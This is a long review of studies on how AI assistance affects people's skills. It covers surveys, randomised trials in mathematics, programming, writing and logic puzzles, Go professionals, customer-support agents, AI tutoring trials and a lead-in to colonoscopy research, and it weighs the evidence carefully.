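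People can misjudge their own work, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they thought AI had made them faster. For *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. They asked about habits that maintain skill, because writers might not know how far their skills had decayed. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported more of these habits, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported more productivity and satisfaction. The survey can't show whether either group became better or worse at writing.

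Gerlich (2025) found a much more striking pattern in a survey of 666 people. *Cognitive Debt* reports that the correlation was 0.72 between AI use and cognitive offloading, and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking. Both are very strong on a scale from −1 to 1. Gerlich treats offloading as the link between AI use and weaker thinking. But the survey measured everything at one time, so the same correlations could arise if weaker thinkers offload more and therefore turn to AI, or if education or age affects all three.

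Daily AI use can correlate strongly with weak critical thinking even when AI does no harm. Suppose 100 people are strong critical thinkers and 100 are weak ones, and nobody's ability changes. If 20 of the strong thinkers and 80 of the weak ones use AI every day, then 80 percent of daily users are weak thinkers, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The correlation between daily use and weak thinking is 0.6.

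Following people over time can help, because it shows which change came first. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent. They also report accuracy on four problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. It fell from 95 percent on the easiest to 81, 67 and finally 48 percent on the hardest. Because these figures compare different problems, they are not evidence that ability declined over the six months.

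The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined. Hümmer and colleagues had no group without AI and did not test the differences statistically. They say that causal claims would need randomised trials. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their answer was right exceeded the share of right answers by 35 percentage points. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT whether they believed their answer was right.

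*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology may have helped keep their minds active, but the correlation may also arise because people whose memory is failing stop using their computers.

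## Experiments that take the AI away from learners

Experiments that assign AI use at random avoid the main weakness of surveys, which is that people choose whether to use AI. Researchers usually have some people practise with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it. Comparing the two groups' results gives an estimate of how one short period of AI use affects skill.

In most of the experiments described here, people who had practised with AI did worse on the test, although learners have gained from AI in some other trials. The size of the loss varies widely, and few researchers waited more than a day or two to measure it.

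### A chatbot and a guided tutor at school

The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 students. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the students came from about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11, and the four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum.

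One group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third group used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions designed to protect learning. Everyone then sat a closed-book exam without AI, and the marks counted towards their grades.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. These percentages are relative to the control group's score. For example, if the control group had averaged 60 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

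The tutor's students more than doubled the control group's practice scores, but they seem to have learned no more than students with a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tools worked and that the tutor worked especially well. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students relied on GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

The researchers decided who got which tool, so the exam results are good evidence that the kind of help matters, but they don't show which feature of the tutor mattered. GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more than GPT Base did, so its help may also have been more accurate. GPT-4 is now an old model. A student with a current one could copy more correct answers, which would make practice scores even less informative, but this trial can't show whether exam scores would also fall further.

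### Fractions, reading and giving up

Unlike the Turkish students, who had grades at stake, the 1,222 American adults in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* had very little to gain or lose. Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited them online for three trials of about 15 minutes each and paid them the same regardless of how many problems they solved.

People in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the answer immediately. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave them three more problems to do without it. Everyone could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

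In the first trial, people practised on 12 fraction problems. On the three test problems, those who had used AI solved 57 percent and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

A flaw in the design probably exaggerated this gap. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone in the control group who couldn't do fractions would fail this check, but someone with AI could pass it by copying. After this check and another for attention, the researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it, so the control group had probably lost many of its weakest members.

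If everyone the researchers dropped had scored zero on the test, both groups would have averaged about 55 percent among all who started, leaving no gap. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who was left out.

Liu and colleagues pointed out the flaw in their first trial and ran a second, with 667 people, to fix it. Everyone did three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the researchers dropped only people who failed an attention check or got all three problems wrong. These checks now removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7 percent with AI and 12.9 percent without. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when they removed the AI, in case losing a sidebar was distracting.

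The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with people who had used AI solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group solving 77 percent. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the control group skipped 7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the gap in solving was about the same, 78 against 85 percent.

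The third trial used reading comprehension questions like those in American college entrance tests. After five practice questions, people who had used AI got 76 percent of the three test questions right, while the control group got 89 percent right. The AI users also skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for the control group. Answers given too quickly for the person to have read the text also counted as skips. Only 168 people remained after exclusions, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

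Five multiple-choice questions are surely too few to change how well an adult reads. More likely, people changed how hard they tried. In all three trials, the difference in skipping is about half the difference in correct answers. Giving up could therefore explain up to about half of the loss, and some people who did answer may have taken less care.

The fractions trials had another weakness as a test of skill. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already come up in practice. Someone who had worked it out once might simply have remembered the answer.

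### Who asked for answers

After the second trial, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The loss seemed to occur only among those who had mainly asked it for answers.

| Group in the second trial | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked the AI for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
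| Had the AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues warn that asking the AI for answers rather than hints did not necessarily cause the worse results, and the table supports their caution. The 37 people who reported not using the AI worked through the problems alone, much as the control group did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the test. The AI can hardly have caused that difference if they didn't use it. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and three easy problems were too few to reveal it.

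People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested from the start. The control group presumably contains similar people, but researchers can't identify them because they had no AI to ask. Comparing answer-seekers with the whole control group therefore can't separate the effect of asking for answers from the effect of any differences that existed beforehand.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* identifies the same limitation in a group of trials that assign access to AI at random but let participants decide how to use it. Researchers could avoid this limitation by randomly giving people either an AI that supplies answers or one that supplies only hints. The Turkish trial came close to this with its two tutors, so it is stronger evidence that the form of help matters.

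### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults have seen fractions before, but the programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) were learning something new of the kind they might need at work. The 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All used the programming language Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio.

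Half the participants had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, and all of them could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, work out what code did and answer questions about concepts, but not write any code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper gives the figure as 17 percent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, so spending less time probably doesn't explain the gap. AI did help some people finish, since four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

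The groups differed most on finding bugs. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing them taught the control group to debug. If so, the AI group missed practice that people need to check AI-written code.

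Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
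| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, with the 86 percent coming from just two people, and the programmers sorted themselves into them. The next two patterns only matched the control group, so the table is little evidence that AI helped anyone learn more than they would have without it.

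The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have learned little because they relied on the AI, or relied on it because they were already struggling. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which counts against retyping as a popular remedy.

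Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping their control group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of that group used it anyway, and about 25 percent did in the next pilot, despite a stricter warning. For the main study, they used another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help, which is a weaker safeguard. Secret AI use during practice would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any skill loss, and secret use on the test could distort the result in either direction.

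### Hints at a price

In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people chose how much AI help to get, so comparing those who asked for it with those who didn't can't show cause. The researchers also varied the price of asking at random, which offers a way around this problem.

Each puzzle required people to put six objects in order. During the 20-minute middle phase, 82 of the 124 participants could get hints from a simulated AI, and the other 42 had no AI. Each hint correctly revealed the position of one object. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each hint they used.

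People bought an average of 6.67 hints at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher price. Everyone then worked alone again. Compared with the first phase, the group without AI had improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive hints by 1.66 and the group with cheap hints by 1.32.

This order fits the idea that easy help weakens learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap hints and no AI passes only a lenient statistical test, and accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The cheap-hint group averaged 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI. About 33 of the 82 people who could buy hints never did, which would make any effect harder to see.

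The researchers also measured how much of the time people worked alone before asking for a hint. People who spent more of the time alone had slightly larger gains, while the number of hints had no detectable association with gains. This fits the common advice to try a problem before asking for help, although people who like puzzles might both try for longer and improve more.

### A surprise test 45 days later

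A test straight after practice may reflect a passing mood, such as annoyance at losing the AI. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before testing students. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and the other half were supposed to use only textbooks, articles, course notes and ordinary web searches.

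On a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent. Irritation can't explain an 11-point gap after six weeks.

The ChatGPT group also reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap to 6.5 points. For a student deciding whether to use ChatGPT, the unadjusted gap is more relevant because studying less is part of the tool's effect, but the two and a half hours saved are also a benefit to weigh.

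There are several reasons for caution:

- Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test. The two groups lost similar numbers, but the missing students might have changed the result.
- Nobody checked whether the control group had really avoided ChatGPT, and about 62 percent of all the students used such tools frequently.
- Each student prepared one topic, whereas the test covered the whole set. Many questions may therefore have been about things a student had only heard classmates present.
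- The statistics on study time don't add up. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a *t*-value (a measure of how clearly two groups differ) of nearly 11, but the paper gives 4.92. The figures for the main result are consistent.

Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The paper illustrates this with forgetting curves that start both groups at 100 percent, but nobody tested the students just after they had studied. The ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

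*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI help with 26 who didn't, using one quiz immediately afterwards and another 48 hours later. The students without AI scored higher both times. They also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so here too the extra time may explain some of the difference.

### Brain recordings and forgotten essays

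The most famous study in this area is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). The news article *Your brain and ChatGPT* describes how 54 people wrote essays on topics from an American college entrance test while wearing headsets with 32 electrodes. One group used ChatGPT, another could search the web but not use AI, and a third had no outside help. Kosmyna and colleagues call their result "cognitive debt", which suggests that saving effort now weakens memory, creativity and critical engagement later.

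The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, or coordinated activity between parts of the brain. But most of the group's recordings were made while they were using ChatGPT. Weaker connectivity during use doesn't show that they had lost any ability, just as, in Alan Kay's comparison, a car passenger's legs do less work than a cyclist's without the muscles necessarily having wasted away.

To look for lasting harm, the researchers held a fourth session in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had written unaided got to use it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session, so the evidence for lasting harm comes from a very small group.

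In a 2026 critique, Stankovic and colleagues praised the data collection but thought that some of the results should be interpreted more conservatively. They objected to the small sample, the methods for analysing the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and missing details that would make the analysis hard to reproduce. Given these criticisms, the recordings are at best weak evidence that using ChatGPT reduces later brain activity, and they are not evidence of damage.

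There is stronger evidence that people remember less of what they write with AI. People who had used ChatGPT struggled to quote from essays they had just written, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* found something similar with code. Immediately after the session, 85 percent of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. Two days later, the figures were 65 and 45 percent, and 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall even part of a line.

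Unsurprisingly, people remember less of what they didn't compose, and someone who forgets a line of code may still be able to write one. But a student who has to defend an essay, or a programmer who has to repair a program, will be at a disadvantage if the work is unfamiliar.

### Small experiments and large effects

The experiments used different tests, so their results are easier to compare as Cohen's *d*, which is nearly the same as the Hedges' *g* used for people working with AI. A value of 0.8 counts as large. In every row below, the people who had used AI did worse.

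| Experiment | People analysed | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, final pilot | 20 | 1.70 |
| Shen and Tamkin, main study | 52 | 0.74 |
| Barcaui | 85 | 0.68 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions trial | 305 | 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions trial | 585 | 0.20 |

The larger experiments almost always found smaller effects. This often happens when small studies that found a large effect by chance get published and noticed while other small studies don't. Shen and Tamkin correctly expected some shrinkage after their pilot, and planned the main study around an effect half as large.

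The tasks may also explain the pattern. Someone meeting a programming library for the first time has much more to learn in half an hour than an adult revising fractions, so they can miss more. Six results are too few to separate these explanations. The Turkish trial, larger than any of them, is missing from the table because its loss is a percentage of grades, which doesn't convert to this scale without more information. Its result is a reason not to assume that every large trial will find a small loss.

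Some experiments find no clear loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or could apply elsewhere (Fan et al., 2025). A trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the second fractions trial.

### From one session to years of use

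None of these experiments followed people who used AI every day for months, and their results can't simply be multiplied to estimate the effect of longer use. If every 15-minute session took another 6 points off a person's score, someone who began at 77 percent would score zero after 13 sessions, which is implausible.

Part of the short-term loss may disappear quickly. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether it lasts even a few hours. But they also suggest it could grow, because once people are used to instant answers, working alone feels slower and more tiring, so they ask for help again and the contrast becomes sharper. A trial that repeated the sessions over several weeks, with an occasional test without AI, could show whether people recover between sessions or give up sooner each time.

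Missed learning is a more straightforward worry because it can add up even if the effect of each session stays the same. The Turkish sessions covered about 15 percent of one semester's mathematics. A student who used an open chatbot the same way for the rest of the course might miss a similar amount in every topic, and later topics often depend on earlier ones. But a student who gets a bad exam mark may start using the chatbot differently, and experiments lasting an hour or two are too short to capture that change.

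Records of what people do over several years can capture such changes, but they lack random assignment. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI, so two people with equally good results there may differ greatly in what they can do without it. Yao therefore checked which users went on to two major competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person.

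The patterns are consistent with the idea that programmers who use AI to support their practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it in place of practice do not. If so, people can have access to the same tools for years and end up with very different skills. But these programmers chose how to use AI, and anyone hoping to reach an international final has an unusually strong reason to keep practising.

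## When AI assistance builds skill

Some people do better work on their own after using AI for a while than they did before. Customer-support agents, writers and professional Go players have all shown this improvement, but consultants who did impressive work with ChatGPT showed no measurable improvement once they no longer had it.

Teachers use the term "scaffolding" for help meant to build skill. The helper supports the learner's own attempt, for example with a hint, and withdraws that support as the learner improves. A driving instructor does this by talking a learner through roundabouts and saying a little less each week, rather than taking the wheel every time.

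### Customer-support agents during outages

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages, starting in 2020. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the agent decided what to send. Agents with access solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled agents improved most, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

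The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, which provided an unplanned test of how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for three months finished chats faster than they had before they first got it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster.

Only agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start showed this gain. Those who mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that trying suggestions let agents see how customers reacted to things such as more sympathy or a quick recap of the problem. The company's usual coaching taught much less, because managers had time to review only a few chats and often just told agents to be quicker. However, agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who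 followed it most may already have been keener to learn.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Compared with before the agents had the assistant, chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages and 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working. Losing the assistant can hardly have made agents faster, so customers probably brought different problems during outages. The researchers also measured only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

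Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats, so agents kept practising without its help. This may partly explain why they learned, though nobody has tested that.

### Writers who saw a better letter

The clearest experimental gain in skill comes from practice with a tool that did most of the writing. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it brief and making it easy to read. One group then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote text according to those principles. A second group practised alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had to improve a new letter without AI.

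People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone (*d* = 0.38, enough to move an average writer to about the 65th percentile), even though they had pressed only about a quarter as many keys while practising. The next day, 87 percent of participants took another test, and the gap was similar (*d* = 0.41). By then, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised.

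In a later experiment with 2,003 people, one group could read a letter the AI had rewritten but not edit it. They improved as much as people who had used the tool, so they probably learned from seeing the example. Another experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with personal feedback from professional editors who averaged 25 years of experience. The AI group scored slightly higher (*d* = 0.20), although readers who chose which applicants to interview liked both groups' letters equally.

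The scores probably overstate how much the tool helped, because they measured how well a letter followed the same five principles the tool applied. Its users had in effect seen a model answer. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, though a rival company's model gave similar results. When people compared letters from the first experiment, the gain was real but modest. They preferred letters from the AI group 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent for letters from those who had practised alone.

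Lira and colleagues doubt that an example alone would teach mathematics or programming as well, because a final answer often doesn't show how to reach it. A reader can see how a good letter is organised, but can't learn to add fractions just from seeing that (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 is 11/20.

### Professional Go players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and from 2017 anyone could study with a program stronger than any human. Professionals are not allowed to use these programs during matches, so records of their moves show how well they have played unassisted over decades.

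Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one such program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that before the first strong public program was released, a professional's average move had a winning probability 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. After its release, that gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 percent, and younger players improved more than older ones.

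Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They looked only at the 60 percent or so of moves that differed from the program's choice. These had improved too.
- They looked at moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games had departed from every earlier game in the records. Most of these later stages showed the improvement as well.
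- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just strayed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no use. Those replies had also improved.

Memory probably helped in the opening, but players seem to have learned something more general about what makes a move good.

There was no control group, because all professionals got access to the programs at about the same time. Chess offers a better comparison because chess computers reached Western European players from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used that gap in *Training with AI* to show that the computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human training partners.

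Players' moves improved, but their openings became less varied. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *The dual edges of AI* that the four most common corner openings used to account for 8 to 13 percent of those played, and that their share rose to as much as 37 percent. The top-ranked players changed their openings most. The researchers think this is because the program doesn't give reasons for its moves, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up.

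The most recent study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), examines how complicated a position players are willing to sustain. It treats each board as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, linking two of these more strongly when a stone placed at random tended to change the program's forecast for both. Complexity is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once. By this measure, professionals have sustained more complex positions since 2016 than before.

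But the rise began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Players have learned to enter harder positions without fully mastering them, and they still make more errors as unresolved fights build up.

Cerioli and colleagues describe AI as "cognitive scaffolding". Scaffolding is usually withdrawn gradually, but Go players have full AI help while studying and none during a match. Knowing they will have to play alone may have the same effect as withdrawing the help gradually.

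### Consultants who performed well and learned little

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports on a 2024 trial at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to use either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, or ordinary web resources, and trained both groups. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks outside their usual skills. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them by itself.

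Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it at coding, 20 points higher at statistics and 18 points higher at prediction. In coding they came close to the company's data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which strengthens people only while they wear it.

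The consultants did no worse than the control group either, so the estimated effect on skill is near zero. Five questions could easily miss a small gain or loss, and one of them only asked for the chance of getting three heads in a row. Giving everyone another coding task without AI would have been more informative. Only 487 of the 986 participants finished both tasks, though similar shares of the two groups dropped out.

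Three hours of using ChatGPT made people worse at judging when to trust it. On all four problems in the final survey that the model couldn't solve, they put its chances of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

### Trials of AI tutors

The consultants were trying to finish a job. AI tutors are supposed to teach, and several recent trials have tested whether they do.

*StudentBench* (2026) gave people an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or no tutoring, between two tests of questions from the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, even though the AI models had only simple instructions on how to plan and teach a lesson. The second test came immediately after the tutoring, however, so the study did not measure how much either group remembered later.

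*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils got help from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and the others only from human tutors. The LearnLM pupils solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7 percent for the others. New problems are a better test than repeated ones, but the trial was small and the companies were assessing their own product.

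Other trials have compared AI tutors with what students would otherwise do, and their results conflict. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared a platform called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the later test, compared with 11.39 for the control group (*g* = 0.33). But 31 percent of the 929 pupils never took that test, and more were missing from the control group than from the Medly group, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

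*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a less encouraging trial at the Technical University of Munich, in which 452 beginners spent 90 minutes on a programming exercise with a scaffolded tutor called Iris, with unrestricted ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI tools raised scores on the exercise. But on a supervised test without AI, neither group had learned more than the students who worked alone, and Iris did no better than ChatGPT. In another trial in the review, students gained 0.24 standard deviations in English and 0.21 on their school's regular exam at the end of the programme. The exam result is especially useful because the school did not write the exam to suit the AI.

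AI tutoring can evidently work, but a chatbot that is called a tutor won't necessarily teach. None of these results shows what students could do months after they last used the tool.

### What the successful cases share

In the cases where skill clearly grew, people saw good work and then had to produce similar work themselves. A support agent read a better reply than they would have written, and soon had to answer another customer without a suggestion. A Go player studied a better move and then played a match without the program. The consultants also saw good work, but they spent only a few hours on it and never had to write code alone.

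Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives more weight to feedback. Agents could revise a suggestion and watch the customer's reaction, whereas a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. Tsipursky treats this as a hypothesis because the studies did not test the possible mechanisms against each other. The writing experiments are some evidence against it, since people who only looked at an example neither revised anything nor saw a reaction, yet learned just as much. Feedback may matter more for skills where people can't recognize good work by looking at it.

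Effort alone doesn't explain which kinds of practice build skill. Harder practice helped the badminton players who mixed their serves, but the people who practised their letters alone worked harder than the AI group and learned less. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) notes that education researchers call the choice between giving help and withholding it the assistance dilemma. A designer can err by giving too much help or too little.

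### Design choices that preserve the useful effort

Giving hints before answers is the most widely tested choice. So far it has been better at preventing harm than at producing gains. The guided tutor in the Turkish school only matched textbooks, and Iris did not help in Munich. A milder version gives answers only when people ask for them. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions, the assistant gave only general guidance unless someone requested the solution. Fewer than 40 percent of people with the basic version ever did. As a group, people with that version scored 62 percent on the test without AI, against 65 percent for people who had never had the assistant, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

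There is a good rationale for requiring an attempt first, but rather little direct evidence. In the logic-puzzle study, the link between trying first and improving was slight, and people chose how long to try. Lira and colleagues also cite research in which people learned more when they tried alone before turning to AI than when they did the reverse. Go players reviewing a match have already made an attempt, because they chose their own moves during play. A chatbot could require an attempt, but a user in a hurry could type anything to get past it.

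Of these choices, a worked example for comparison has the strongest evidence, at least for writing. It took less time than practice, and the benefit was still there a day later. For mathematics, the example would have to include the steps, and the learner would need a new problem afterwards to check whether they had understood them.

Penalising help, as the logic-puzzle study did, changes behaviour more reliably than it improves learning. In the fractions experiment, one version awarded 10 points for a correct answer without help or with general guidance only, 5 points if the person had used an intermediate result and 1 point if they had asked for the solution. People with this version sought help on 23 percent fewer problems but did no better on the final test. They still asked for the full answer on 63 percent of the problems where they used the assistant. The penalty seems to have discouraged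 them from seeking help in general, including the kind that might have taught them something.

A version that challenged users about their own habits worked better. Between problems, it told them how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their skill, and asked them to reflect on whether they understood. This roughly halved the odds that they would ask for an answer. It also multiplied the odds of a correct answer on the final test by 1.51, which would raise a 50 percent chance of solving a problem to about 60 percent. About as many people asked for at least one answer as without the feedback, but fewer began asking every time. After requesting one solution, people requested the next in 56 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it.

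The improvement on the test is uncertain. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, but the ordinary margin of error just includes no effect. The evidence that questions about the subject matter help is weaker still. Tutors in the Eedi trial praised the Socratic questions that LearnLM drafted, but the trial did not test the questions separately. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* researchers have measured the effect of their challenges only while the AI was on the screen.

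Scaffolding by definition includes fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, but fading has the least evidence behind it of any design choice. None of the trials described here reduced AI help step by step. The outages suggest that timing matters, because support agents showed little improvement without AI after one month of using it and more after three. Fading also requires a way to judge when the learner is ready. Scores with AI are a poor guide to that, so the system would need to test people without help from time to time.

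### Study modes and the people who avoid them

AI companies have built several of these ideas into their products. ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasise guiding questions over finished answers. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the ChatGPT and Gemini modes in live classrooms. The Eedi trial is the nearest evidence for Google's approach, but its pupils used a school platform with human tutors involved, and a student using Guided Learning at home has neither.

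That student can also switch the guidance off. The Hechinger Report describes a laboratory study of essay writing in which students easily got around a guardrail meant to stop ChatGPT from writing for them. A study mode is even easier to avoid, because the ordinary chatbot is in the same app. Trials in which researchers choose the tool measure the effect of guidance on people who get it, so they probably overstate how much it would help people who can turn it off.

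Many people will want to leave a system that guides them instead of giving answers. Research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* found that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them depend on the system more. In the fractions experiment, people with less confidence in their ability asked for more answers and scored lower on the test. The learners who would gain most from guidance may therefore be the first to abandon it. Feedback on people's habits avoids part of this problem because they can still get answers.

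Companies may not try very hard to keep people in these modes. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI developers have no apparent economic incentive to reduce over-reliance, especially if that means encouraging people to use the product less. They call for information campaigns and regulation. Developers do offer study modes, which suggests they see some demand for learning, but a company can profit from offering such a mode even if few people use it.

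Employers have a better reason to care, since they pay for the mistakes their staff make when a system fails. The support company's tool sped up service and seems to have made its agents more capable, and the letter-writers learned more in less time. Where a good example teaches the skill, people can learn and work faster at once. Learning and speed conflict more in mathematics and programming, where the quickest help is often an answer that teaches very little.

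## Experienced professionals after months of working with AI

Most people in the trials of tutors and study tools were still learning. Experienced professionals could lose skills they already have, and some have now worked with AI for months or years. The best measurements of how well they perform without it come from colonoscopy. Researchers in Poland found that doctors' unassisted performance fell after AI was introduced, while researchers in Norway found no clear change after it was taken away.

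### What a colonoscopy measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel. While slowly withdrawing the tube, the doctor inspects the lining on a screen for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Removing an adenoma can prevent cancer, but small or flat ones are easy to miss.

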